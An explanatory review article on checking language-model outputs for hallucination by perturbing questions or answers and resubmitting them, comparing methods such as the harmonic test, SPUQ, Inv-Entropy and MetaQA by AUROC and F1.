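# Checking Generated Summaries and Stories by Altering the Output and Feeding It Back to the Model

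## What it means to alter an output and feed it back

Large language models generate text in reply to a written request, or prompt. Their replies can be fluent but wrong, and users often have no correct answer to compare them with. One family of checks doesn't need a correct answer. The checker changes something slightly, queries the model again, and sees whether the result holds. Researchers developed these checks mostly on questions with short answers, such as a name, a date or a number. People also use models to write summaries and stories. For these, a checker can change the model's own output.

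Suppose a model summarises an engineers' report on a road bridge: "Inspectors found cracks in two of the six piers, and the council may close the bridge in spring." The checker replaces "may close" with "is considering closing", which leaves the meaning roughly as it was. A small, deliberate change like this is a *perturbation*. The checker then gives the altered summary back to the model, along with the report and a request to revise the summary. Giving a model's output back to it as input, altered or not, is *resubmission*. The new summary keeps the possible closure in spring but says that three piers have cracks. The perturbation did not involve the piers, so the checker has a reason to look that number up, because the comparison alone does not show whether two or three is correct.

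The checker could instead have changed "two" to "four". This reverses the expected result, because a model that draws on the report should put "two" back. A new summary that keeps "four" suggests copying. So the checker has to decide before the run which parts of the output should stay the same and which should change.

Researchers have tested the steps of this procedure separately. No published experiment appears to have applied the whole procedure to summaries or stories and measured whether the unstable parts of the output were the wrong ones. Support for the full procedure is therefore inferred from related experiments.

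### Tools for comparing outputs

The bridge check is a *black-box method*, meaning it needs only the model's text. Other methods read the probabilities or internal states behind the text. Wang and Zhang (2026) note in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that many commercial models are available only through interfaces that hide those signals, so a black-box method is often the only feasible one.

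Comparing many texts by eye takes too long, so most comparisons rely on two automatic tools, embeddings and entailment classifiers. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and texts with similar meanings get nearby lists. One text *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is, which a trained classifier usually judges. Entailment can hold in one direction only. For example, "The service launched on 1 October 1998" entails "the service launched in 1998", but not the reverse. Researchers therefore commonly treat two texts as equivalent when each entails the other.

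Both tools can give misleading results. As Wang and Zhang note, texts with different wording may still agree on the facts. Similar texts can also differ in a crucial detail, as the two bridge summaries do in a single word. Long texts tend to agree on some points and disagree on others, so researchers often split them into *claims*, single statements to check one at a time. "Two of the six piers have cracks" is one claim and "the council may close the bridge in spring" is another.

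### Four tests that are easy to confuse

**Altering the question.** Here the tester changes the prompt and compares the answers, without feeding any output back to the model. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, expanded 100 grade-school maths problems into 4,473 tests. Some paraphrased the problem, some added misspellings or changed the layout, and others inserted irrelevant sentences, padding or contradictory instructions. None of these changes affected the correct answer. Another group of tests made the problem unanswerable, so the correct response was to refuse or object. The stronger of the four models coped well with rewording, noise and formatting. Under contradictory instructions, every model's accuracy fell below 80% of its starting level at some severity. Golsefid scored all the tests against known answers,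 so the study measures how easily a perturbation breaks a model, not whether instability can expose errors when the answers are unknown. Other versions of the test do aim to expose such errors. The harmonic test in *Harmonic LLMs are Trustworthy* (2024), for example, adds random characters to the question.

*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) describes a method that rewrites an answer with synonyms, or negates it, and has a model judge the altered versions. This method feeds an altered output back to a model, but the model returns a judgement, so there is no second text to compare with the first.

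A tester can return all or part of an output to the model for another attempt. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's written reasoning on maths and science problems three quarters of the way through and had the model finish it again. Correct final answers reappeared more often than wrong ones. The cut is the perturbation, and the tester resubmits the part of the output that remains.

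**Asking for a rewrite.** The model paraphrases, translates or edits a text, and its result becomes the next input, sometimes for many rounds. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran 15 rounds of paraphrasing and found that the wording tended to alternate between two similar forms rather than settle on a *fixed point*, a text that the model returns unchanged. Other rewriting experiments found that the content drifted. In one example from *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), 100 translations into Thai and back turned a news item about a fined lorry driver into one about a small car receiving compensation. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) reports that repeated rewriting makes text sound more certain than its source, as if "may close" became "will close". *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel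 and Neville, 2026) had models edit real documents and then undo the edits. Three leading models of the time lost about 25% of the content on average over 20 steps. The researchers used the human-written originals of the lorry story and the edited documents as the standard, so the changes measure damage done by rewriting and are not evidence of errors in the originals.

Three of the tests feed an output back to the model and ask for a verdict, another attempt or a rewrite. Altering the question doesn't involve feeding back an output. The bridge run alters the answer, as the verdict test does, and produces a new text to compare, as the other two do. No experiment has directly tested this combination on summaries or stories.

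Whether a model corrects an altered text also depends on whose turn the text appears in. Chat models receive a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the model's. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's turn or at the start of the model's own reply. Across 14 open models without special training in step-by-step reasoning, the rate of reaching the correct answer was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own turn. If a tester resubmits an altered summary as the start of the model's reply, the model might therefore leave "four piers" unchanged, even if it would have corrected the same words in a user's message. The effect is smaller for mistakes that models make unprompted. When Tsui moved such mistakes into the user's turn, models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so most went uncorrected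 in either position.

### Why a stable output may be right, and why it may not

*Consistency* is agreement between outputs that ought to agree. *Reliability* is how much someone can trust an output to be correct, or faithful to its source. People run all these tests hoping that consistency can serve as a proxy for reliability.

The hope is reasonable because, where nothing in training or in the prompt determines an answer, a model can produce many wrong ones, and random sampling decides which appears. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the target of the drug sotorasib. Under identical instructions, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. The paper calls such arbitrary errors confabulations, which are one kind of *hallucination*,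 the broader term for generated content that is false or that the source does not support. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) turns the underlying assumption into a statistically testable hypothesis that a correct output resembles the other outputs for the same input more than an incorrect one does. This held on average in all eight of the paper's datasets, but an average allows for many exceptions, which fall into two kinds.

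| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | Asked which European country has fado as its national music, the model answers Portugal every time. | Asked for the capital of Australia, a model answers Sydney every time. |
| **Unstable** | Asked when BSkyB's digital service launched, the model sometimes answers "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". | Asked what the stard10 protein does, the model names a different function each time, from cell movement to the breakdown of fats. |

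The Sydney case is invented. The other three come from Farquhar and colleagues, who sampled repeated answers to an unchanged question, so the table illustrates consistency in general, not the effect of a perturbation. The BSkyB answers do not contradict each other, but a strict test of equivalence counts them as unstable because the precise date entails the year but not the reverse. Some instability therefore comes from the test itself. This can happen in many more ways with summaries, since two good summaries of the same report can differ in detail, order and emphasis.

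Stable errors are the more serious problem because they pass consistency tests. They can arise when a model learns a common misconception from its training data. Measuring how badly they affect the tests requires a way to grade uncertainty scores.

### Grading an uncertainty score with AUROC

An *uncertainty score* is a number meant to be higher when an output is more likely to be wrong. A tester might use the share of claims that change after resubmission. Testers usually evaluate such a score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one.

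Suppose two wrong outputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct outputs score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each wrong output with each correct one gives six pairs. The wrong output at 0.9 outranks all three correct ones, and the wrong output at 0.4 outranks those at 0.3 and 0.1 but not the one at 0.5. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is about 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

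The AUROC doesn't show what fraction of flagged outputs are wrong, which a user would want to know. If the checker flags everything above 0.45, one of the two flagged outputs is wrong. If there were a hundred correct outputs at each of the three correct scores, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but only one of the 101 flagged outputs would be wrong. The AUROC also depends on which outputs are paired. Iwase and colleagues compare only answers to the same problem, because a score can have a high AUROC across a mixed set just by tracking which problems are hard.

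Farquhar and colleagues used this measure to grade *semantic entropy*, which is computed by grouping sampled answers by meaning and rises as the answers spread over more groups. Its grade averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task with sentence-length answers, counting errors of every kind. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 extra answers to each question and labelled an error "self-consistent" if all 15 meant the same as the model's original wrong answer. Semantic entropy's grade was between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors, depending on the model and dataset, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

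Much of that collapse follows from the definition, because errors chosen for agreement between samples will get low scores on a measure of disagreement. But the definition doesn't determine how common such errors are. In Tan and colleagues' comparison of open models from 2024, which had 1 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. If newer models follow the same pattern, a larger share of their errors will be ones that repetition cannot expose. A second model may help, since a larger model from another developer consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that one model consistently got wrong.

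### What counts as an error

Computing an AUROC requires outputs that have already been labelled right or wrong. Labelling short answers is fairly simple, because an answer is wrong if it disagrees with the accepted one. Golsefid counted a number as correct if it was within 0.1% of the reference, and Tan and colleagues had a language model judge whether an answer meant the same as the reference.

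A summary is faithful if its source supports its claims. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) gives an example of a summary that reports a negative leg ultrasound the source document does not support. The patient may well have had a clear scan, but the summary is still unfaithful. By the same standard, a summary that accurately repeats a mistake in its source contains no hallucination.

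Scoring faithfulness takes a lot of work, so some studies use something easier to measure. Xiao and colleagues counted an output as correct when its Rouge-L score, which reflects the longest sequence of words it shares in order with a reference text, reached 0.5 for short answers and 0.2 for summaries. A faithful summary that picks out different points from the reference could fail this test, and a bridge summary with the wrong number of cracked piers would probably pass. Other researchers plant the errors themselves. For *LongNovel* (2026), a test set for hallucination detectors, they had models rewrite human-written summaries of novels to introduce specified types of error. Two annotators checked 204 of the summaries and reached an agreement of 0.902 on which contained hallucinations, though they saw each bad summary beside its good counterpart, which makes the task easier. This method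 also alters summaries deliberately, but it does so to create known errors, and the original summaries were written by people rather than a model.

A story usually has no source and doesn't have to match the world, so a talking fox is not an error. Its errors are internal contradictions, which can involve time, people or the rules of the invented world. For example, a character dies in one chapter and speaks in a later one, or a locked room turns out to have an open door that nobody opened. Disagreement between two stories written from the same prompt reveals little about either, because they may share no events and both be free of error. A more informative test would change one established fact, such as which sister owns the house, and ask the model to revise the rest. A good revision would differ from the original wherever the plot depends on that fact, so later scenes that stayed the same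 would need checking.

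## The harmonic test and Inv-Entropy on short answers

A short question has no plot or source document to revise, so the tester alters the question itself. A simpler alternative is to ask the same question several times. Altering the question is worth the extra effort only if it exposes errors that repetition misses.

In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested repeated sampling on Apple's on-device language model, which has about 3 billion parameters. They drew five samples per question and scored an answer as doubtful when the samples disagreed. This score had an AUROC of 0.749 on trivia questions and 0.789 on grade-school maths. Signals from a single answer did worse. The model's stated confidence was about 99% almost regardless of whether it was right, and it ranked answers barely better than guessing. Answer length reached an AUROC of 0.680 on maths but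 was useless on trivia. When the model abstained whenever its samples disagreed, its accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 43% to 83%, but this required extra calls and produced fewer answers.

### From the mean-value property to gamma

*Harmonic LLMs are Trustworthy*, a paper by four researchers at Visa, introduced the harmonic test, which is based on a property of harmonic functions. A function is harmonic if its second derivatives along the coordinate axes sum to zero. Equivalently, its value at any point equals its average over any ball centred on that point, which is called the mean-value property. In one dimension, the harmonic functions are straight lines. For example, 2x + 1 has the value 7 at x = 3, and its average between 2 and 4 is also 7. The curve x² is not harmonic, because its value at x = 3 is 9 but its average between 2 and 4 is 9⅓.

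Gamma is the size of this gap:

γ = | f(x) − average of f over a ball around x |

Gamma is 0 for the line and ⅓ for the curve. Steepness doesn't affect it, so a line with a slope of 1,000 also has a gamma of 0. The Visa researchers wanted this because some answers should change quickly with the input. For example, the correct answer to "What is 5 + k × x?" changes a lot with x when k is large. The researchers had already used gamma on models with numerical inputs.

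A language model takes a string and returns a string, so the researchers needed substitutes for the ball, the average and the subtraction.

1. Ask the question at temperature zero, the setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's replies, and keep the answer.
2. Make ten copies of the question and append one to three random control characters to each. These are non-printing codes, numbers 0 to 31 in the ASCII character set, which seldom carry meaning in the text that models learn from.
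3. Put all ten copies to the model.
4. Convert the eleven answers into embeddings and add up the ten that came from altered questions. The sum points in the same direction as the average.
5. Take the sine of the angle between the original answer's embedding and that sum. This is gamma.

The ten altered questions approximate the ball, so they should surround the original evenly. The researchers checked this on 100 sentences and found that the average embedding of ten altered versions stayed within a cone of 11 degrees. They considered that adequate, but it is loose relative to the scores, because the sine of 11 degrees is 0.19, which is larger than some of the gammas they treat as warnings.

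Four of their examples, all from GPT-4 in March 2024, show how the score behaves.

| Question | Answers | Gamma | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 2+2? | "4" every time | 0 | Yes |
| What religion was Mary Queen of Scots? | "a Roman Catholic" or "Roman Catholic" | 0.044 | Yes |
| Solve an endlessly nested fraction of sevens | √(1/7), 1/7, 1/6, √(8/7) and others | 0.151 | No, the problem has no determinate answer |
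| What is Martin Cooper doing now? | Accounts that differ in wording and detail | 0.268 | Yes |

The highest gamma belongs to a set of acceptable answers. A list of films directed by Angelina Jolie, which wrongly included one she did not direct, scored 0.257, just below the harmless Martin Cooper answers. The researchers acknowledge the problem and say that no specific gamma marks where doubt should begin. They claim instead that a gamma near zero indicates an answer people can trust.

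### The human ratings

The researchers tested this claim on 100 questions from each of three sets: web trivia, common-sense questions from a set called TruthfulQA, and simple programming tasks. Five larger models answered all three sets. Two small ones, Llama2-7B and MPT-7B, answered only the trivia, because they often hung or produced pages of output on the other sets. Annotators rated the answers from 0 (totally false or irrelevant) to 5 (correct, with nothing irrelevant). Their agreement was reasonable, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.6, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

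That gives 17 combinations of model and question set. In 14 of them, answers with a gamma below 0.05 had a higher average rating than all the model's answers together. The average gain across all 17 was about a quarter of a point. GPT-4's average rose from 4.59 to 4.83 on programming, and Claude-2.1's rose from 3.86 to 4.41 on TruthfulQA, but Mixtral-8x7B's fell from 4.23 to 3.90 on programming. MPT-7B, the weakest model, had the largest gain, from 2.99 to 3.81 on trivia, though only 8% of its answers fell below the threshold.

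So gamma does carry some information about quality. But the headline result, that low-gamma answers generally score 4 or more, is weaker than it sounds. Low-gamma answers averaged at least 4 in 13 of the 17 combinations, but the models' unfiltered answers also did so in 13, because most of these models were good at most of these questions.

The rating rules are a further complication because, on programming tasks, they counted "I don't know" as an honest and therefore trustworthy reply. Such replies are probably also stable, so part of the link between stability and quality may come from refusals rather than correct answers. The test also penalizes models that vary their wording. Between 6% and 12% of Claude-2.1's answers fell below 0.05, depending on the question set, so a user who trusted only those would have rejected about nine in ten answers from a model whose average rating was around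 4. The researchers report averages and fitted lines but no AUROC, so their results cannot be compared directly with the 0.749 that Pandey and colleagues obtained by repetition.

### Disagreements that cancel out

Part of the problem comes from averaging the answers before comparing them. Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions and the original answer pointed along (1, 0). Five of the new answers point 30 degrees to one side, at (0.87, 0.5), and five point 30 degrees to the other, at (0.87, −0.5). Their sum is about (8.7, 0), which points in the same direction as the original, so gamma is 0 even though none of the ten new answers matches the original and they split into two groups.

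If the ten new answers all point 30 degrees to the same side, they agree with each other perfectly. Their sum is about (8.7, 5), and gamma is the sine of 30 degrees, or 0.5.

Real embeddings have many more dimensions, so exact cancellation is unlikely, but partial cancellation is to be expected. If ten answers each lie 30 degrees from the original in ten unrelated directions, gamma is about 0.18. A model that gives ten different answers would score roughly a third as high as one that gives the same alternative ten times. To catch arbitrary errors, which show up as scatter, the ten different answers should score higher. The Mary Queen of Scots example is a small case of a uniform shift, since nine of the ten altered questions led GPT-4 to drop the same "a".

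The repair is simple. Comparing each new answer with the original separately, and averaging the similarities afterwards, gives 0.87 in all three arrangements.

### Smooth is not the same as correct

Even a perfect measure of smoothness would not show that an answer is correct. Adding a constant to a harmonic function produces another harmonic function, so a harmonic function can be wrong everywhere. The Visa researchers give an example of a stable wrong answer. They asked ChatGPT for the surname of a former mayor and billionaire businessman named Bill, who had worked in technology and had three children. The correct answer was Haslam, but ChatGPT answered "Gates" every time, which gave a gamma of 0.

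Control characters don't change what a question means, so all ten copies have the same correct answer, and a model that always gave that answer in the same words would have a gamma of 0. But the test infers correctness from stability, and the mathematics of harmonic functions doesn't justify that inference. The researchers rely instead on an assumption about training data, which they present as a hypothesis. They argue that a stable answer agrees with what the model learned, and that with enough data from varied sources, what it learned should converge on what the internet accepts as true. They attribute the Gates answer to biased data.

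The harmonic condition is also a strange test to use here. If the correct answer is the same for all ten copies, the model's answers should be the same too. The mean-value property allows them to vary as long as the variation cancels. This makes sense when the inputs are quantities that affect the answer, but a tab character at the end of a question gives the model no good reason to answer differently. Checking whether the answers agree would be simpler and stricter.

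The paper's closing discussion lists summarisation, question answering and coding as uses where hallucination is an obstacle. It treats stories and poems separately because there "hallucination is actually a feature". The researchers suggest several extensions that they did not test: misspellings, synonyms or paraphrases in place of control characters, a small language model to compare the meanings of answers, anywhere from 1 to 100 altered copies, and automatic retraining in areas where gamma is high. They did try random characters from the wider UTF-8 set to find questions that provoke false answers. In one search, the model first answered a question about the "9 quarks" of particle physics (there are six) correctly, then made false statements after a character or two was added, while gamma rose from 0.083 to 0.146. All of these ideas alter the question or change how the answers are compared.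 Neither the original paper nor its revised version proposes altering an output and resubmitting it, and the experiments contain no summaries or stories.

### Paraphrasing the question

Another method from 2024, SPUQ (sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification), compares the answers one at a time. The tester rewrites the question, changes the system message or varies the temperature, and collects a new answer each time. In the version that Wang and Zhang set out, the confidence in the original answer a₀ to the original question q₀ is

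confidence = Σᵢ s(a₀, aᵢ) s(q₀, qᵢ) / Σᵢ s(q₀, qᵢ)

where s is the similarity of two embeddings and i runs over the altered questions. This is an average of how closely the new answers match the original, with more weight on the questions that stayed closest to the original. Suppose one rewrite has a similarity of 0.9 to the question and draws an identical answer, while a looser one, at 0.6, draws an answer with a similarity of 0.4. The confidence is (0.9 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 1.5, or 0.76. Opposite disagreements can't cancel, because the formula never adds the answers together.

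Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, offer a mathematical reason for perturbing questions at all. Let t(x) be the true answer and m(x) the model's answer, both simplified to single numbers that change smoothly with an input x. Some changes to x leave t as it was, just as a paraphrase leaves the right answer as it was. Their lemma considers small random steps, of typical size σ, in only those directions. It shows that

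variance of m / σ² ≈ |∇m|² sin² θ

Here ∇m is the gradient of the model, which points in the direction where its answer rises fastest, and θ is the angle between that gradient and the gradient of the truth. The proof uses the fact that m is nearly linear over small steps, so its variance depends only on the part of ∇m that lies along the permitted directions, which has length |∇m| sin θ. The remaining terms vanish as σ shrinks.

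Suppose there are two inputs, a and b, and the truth depends only on a, so t = a, but the model computes m = a + 0.5b. Steps along b don't change the truth, but they change the model's answer with a variance of 0.25σ², as the lemma predicts. A model that computes m = a + 100 has zero variance but is always wrong by 100.

The lemma therefore links variance to a mismatch in how the model and the truth respond to changes, not to the size of the model's error. It does support half of the argument. If the answers differ while the truth stays fixed, at least some must be wrong, though the one to the original question may be right. But the lemma doesn't show that answers are right when they agree. Song and colleagues also point out that no one can vary language in exactly the permitted directions. Their own perturbation program, GAAP, swaps keywords for related words and splices sentences together.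 Given a question about which golfer won two championships in 1982, it produced versions that asked which "driver" or "medalist" did so.

### How Inv-Entropy computes its score

In the main experiments, a model wrote nine paraphrases of each question, which makes ten questions with the original. Song and colleagues then built two tables of similarities, one for the questions and one for their answers. The entry for questions i and j in the first table, or matrix, is

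Qᵢⱼ = s(qᵢ, qⱼ) / Σₖ s(qᵢ, qₖ)

Dividing by the sum makes each row add up to 1. A row can then serve as a set of probabilities for hopping from one question to another, with hops to similar questions more likely. The second matrix, A, does the same for the answers. Multiplying them as AQ describes a hop between similar answers followed by a hop between similar questions. Song and colleagues treat the result as the probability that a given question lies behind a given answer, which is the "inverse" in the method's name. The score uses the diagonal entries pᵢ, which pair each answer with its own question:

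H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

A higher H is meant to indicate more uncertainty. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, the researchers also asked it each question several times, drew one answer per question at random, computed H, and averaged the results over many draws.

The score can register disagreement among the answers only when the paraphrases measurably differ from one another. Suppose there are ten questions, each with a similarity of 0.8 to every other. If all ten answers are identical, every pᵢ is 0.1 and H is 2.30. If the answers have nothing in common, every pᵢ is about 0.12 and H rises to 2.57, as it should. But if the paraphrases are perfect, with a similarity of 1 to each other, every pᵢ is 0.1 and H is 2.30 whatever the answers are. This is in tension with the lemma, which calls for changes that preserve meaning. It may also partly explain why GAAP, with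 its looser rewordings, gave a higher AUROC than ordinary paraphrasing on all three question sets where Song and colleagues compared them.

On GPT-3.5-Turbo, Inv-Entropy had the highest AUROC on all five question sets. The competing method in the fourth column is DegMat for TriviaQA and GSM8K, and LUQ for the other three. DegMat scores how strongly repeated answers support each other, and LUQ was designed for long texts. Both involve asking the model the same question repeatedly.

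| Question set | Inv-Entropy | Inv-Entropy, each question asked once | Best rival | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.788 | 0.743 | 0.734 | 0.579 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.740 | 0.720 | 0.726 | 0.679 |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 0.703 | 0.659 | 0.675 | 0.661 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 0.780 | 0.604 | 0.648 | 0.518 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 0.695 | 0.677 | 0.678 | 0.589 |

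The margins of error are mostly around 0.05, and only the lead on MMLU is clearly larger than that. The third column, where the researchers asked each of the ten questions only once, matters more for the comparison with repetition. There, Inv-Entropy stayed ahead of the best rival only on TriviaQA, and its score on MMLU dropped from 0.780 to 0.604. Much of the advantage depends on combining paraphrases with repeated asking, which multiplies the number of calls.

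One of the baselines also looks wrong. Kernel language entropy, another method based on repeated answers, scored between 0.33 and 0.36 on all five sets. Scores that far below 0.5 mean the method tended to rank wrong answers as more reliable than correct ones, yet Wang and Zhang later measured an average of 0.78 for the same method on other models. Perhaps the sign was reversed somewhere. Flipping it would give about 0.65, which is still below Inv-Entropy's score. The anomaly is still a reason to be cautious about the rest of the table.

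Song and colleagues also propose a way to grade uncertainty scores without an answer key, by counting how often a score rises as the temperature rises. Inv-Entropy does well on this too. However, the count only shows that a score follows the randomness of the model's output. A model can be wrong at every temperature, so the count doesn't show whether the score detects wrong answers.

### Does perturbing beat asking again?

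Wang and Zhang ran the broadest comparison so far, testing 24 black-box methods on DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini and two sizes of Qwen3. The methods included SPUQ and Inv-Entropy but not the harmonic test. Three of the question sets called for free-form answers. TriviaQA has standalone trivia questions, HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts, and CoQA has questions that follow one another in a conversation about a passage. Each test used 500 questions. Methods based on repetition drew five answers to the original question, while SPUQ and Inv-Entropy used one answer to the original and one to each of four rewrites.

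The eleven methods that compare sampled answers had similar AUROCs when averaged over the three sets and four models. SelfCheck, which looks for contradictions between an answer and fresh samples, had the highest at 0.783. SPUQ was sixth at 0.776, and Inv-Entropy was last at 0.756. This was a reduced version of Inv-Entropy, with half as many questions as the original and no repeats, so the result is weak evidence about the full version. But the reduced version had the lowest calibration error of the eleven, meaning its scores best matched the actual rate of correct answers. Wang and Zhang give calibration error less weight because many of the methods' scores had to be rescaled before they could be read as probabilities.

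The closest thing to a direct test of perturbation is to set SPUQ against semantic embedding uncertainty, or SEU, which averages the similarity between answers to the unchanged question. Both methods used the same embedding model and the same number of answers. Overall SPUQ led by 0.01. That average hides a split:

| AUROC averaged over four models | SPUQ (rewritten questions) | SEU (same question) |
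|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA and HotpotQA | 0.800 | 0.770 |
| CoQA | 0.728 | 0.757 |

SPUQ was ahead for every model on TriviaQA and HotpotQA and behind for every model on CoQA. Some of its lead may come from comparing the new answers with the one under test, rather than from rewriting. SEU instead compares all the samples with each other. SelfCheck, which also focuses on the answer under test but does no rewriting, averaged 0.793 on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, nearly matching SPUQ.

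The results for GPT-5-mini support perturbation most strongly. On TriviaQA, SPUQ and Inv-Entropy ranked first and second among the eleven methods, with 0.786 and 0.774, while SelfCheck scored 0.724. This would fit Tan and colleagues' finding that self-consistent errors make up a growing share of errors in larger models, if rewording a question changes some of those wrong answers. The evidence is thin because GPT-5-mini got about 88% of the questions right, leaving only around 60 wrong answers to rank.

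Asking the model about its confidence worked better than either approach. SteerConf had the highest average AUROC, 0.826. It asks the question under a series of instructions that push the model to be more cautious or more confident, then combines the model's stated confidence with the agreement between its answers. This also perturbs the prompt, but it changes the instructions about confidence rather than the question. VPD, which has the model list several candidate answers with a probability for each, reached 0.825 when repeated five times. With a single call it reached 0.771, almost the same as SPUQ with five calls.

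For standalone questions, rewriting gives at most a small improvement over asking again. The loss on CoQA is more relevant to summaries, because a correct CoQA answer, like a correct summary, depends on a text given to the model. The loss may occur because a follow-up question such as "And where did she go?" relies on the earlier conversation, and a rewrite can easily lose that connection. Wang and Zhang did not test this explanation.

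## Asking a model to judge altered answers in MetaQA and MetaRAG

MetaQA, which Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues describe in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, alters the answer and asks the model whether each altered version is true. The methods described so far instead alter the question and compare the answers.

### Metamorphic relations

The idea comes from software testing, where testers often don't know what a program should output but do know how two of its outputs should be related. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 37.2 degrees can still check that a program gives the same value for 142.8 degrees, because sin x = sin(180° − x). Such a rule is called a *metamorphic relation*, which Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) define in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* as a property that must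 hold across several inputs and their outputs if the system is correct. Testers may build the later inputs from earlier outputs, as MetaQA does.

If the two sines differ, at least one is wrong, but both may still be wrong when they agree, since a program that returned 0.5 for every angle would pass. These checks need no answer key, so testers can run them in bulk. For *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests on three language models using 36 relations. A violation is weaker evidence of an error in language than in sines, because a rewording can accidentally change the meaning.

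### How MetaQA scores an answer

1. Ask the question and tell the model to answer in a short factual sentence.
2. Have the same model write paraphrases and negations of that sentence. The researchers settled on ten altered versions as a balance between accuracy and cost.
3. Show the model each version separately and ask whether it is factual. The model replies "yes", "no" or "not sure". Separate requests keep one verdict from influencing the next.
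4. Score the verdicts. For a paraphrase, "yes" scores 0 and "no" scores 1. For a negation, "yes" scores 1 and "no" scores 0. "Not sure" always scores 0.5. The average is the uncertainty score, and MetaQA flags the answer if it reaches a threshold, normally 0.5.

Here is how this could work for a model that answers "Sydney is the capital of Australia". The verdicts are invented.

| Altered answer | Type | Verdict | Score |
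|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's capital city is Sydney. | Paraphrase | Yes | 0 |
| Sydney serves as the capital of Australia. | Paraphrase | No | 1 |
| The city that is Australia's capital is Sydney. | Paraphrase | Not sure | 0.5 |
| Sydney is not the capital of Australia. | Negation | Yes | 1 |
| The capital of Australia is not Sydney. | Negation | Yes | 1 |
| Australia does not have Sydney as its capital. | Negation | No | 0 |

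The scores add up to 3.5, and 3.5 / 6 is 0.58, so MetaQA flags the answer.

The negations guard against a model that tends to say "yes". Let p be the share of paraphrases that the model accepts and q the share of negations. With equal numbers of each and no "not sure" verdicts,

score = (1 − p + q) / 2

The score reaches 0.5 when the model accepts negations at least as often as paraphrases. A model that says "yes" to everything or is never sure scores 0.5 whatever the answer was, so a score of 0.5 can reflect either contradiction or ignorance.

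### MetaQA against SelfCheckGPT

The researchers used 1,582 questions: 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions; 610 from HotpotQA; and 155 from FreshQA, which includes questions about changing facts. They tested four models that are now old, with error rates from 17% to 55% across models and question sets. They compared their method with SelfCheckGPT, which asks the same question repeatedly and checks whether the new answers support the original.

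They graded both methods by precision, the share of flagged answers that were wrong, and recall, the share of wrong answers that the method flagged. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is high only when both are high. The table gives averages over the three question sets.

| Model | MetaQA precision | MetaQA recall | MetaQA F1 | SelfCheckGPT precision | SelfCheckGPT recall | SelfCheckGPT F1 |
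|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.699 | 0.504 | 0.584 | 0.625 | 0.306 | 0.403 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.615 | 0.686 | 0.644 | 0.654 | 0.377 | 0.455 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.717 | 0.432 | 0.589 | 0.584 | 0.376 | 0.449 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.615 | 0.328 | 0.427 | 0.521 | 0.147 | 0.229 |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different F1 averages for Mistral-7B, 0.435 for MetaQA and 0.205 for SelfCheckGPT, but MetaQA's figure is roughly double in both cases. Most of its advantage is in recall, though it still missed about half of GPT-4o's wrong answers and two thirds of Mistral-7B's. With GPT-3.5, its precision was lower than SelfCheckGPT's, which contradicts the paper's claim that MetaQA led on every measure for every model.

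Flagging every answer also gives a high F1 when errors are common. GPT-3.5 got 55% of the HotpotQA questions wrong, so flagging everything would give a precision of 0.55, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.71. MetaQA's F1 was 0.72. Mistral-7B got 51% wrong, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.68, while MetaQA's was 0.50. MetaQA was far more useful for GPT-4o, which got 28% wrong. Its F1 was 0.66, against 0.44 for flagging everything. In all three cases, MetaQA's precision was well above the model's error rate, so the answers it flagged were wrong more often than the model's answers overall.

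The comparison may have been unfair to SelfCheckGPT, which depends on random differences between answers. Yang and colleagues state that they ran every model at temperature 0.1, which leaves little randomness. They also report that SelfCheckGPT worked best at 0.5, and it isn't clear which setting produced the main results. The two methods used similar numbers of tokens (words or pieces of words). MetaQA used 14 to 16 times as many as asking the question once, and SelfCheckGPT used 18 to 22 times as many.

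### An error that repetition reproduces

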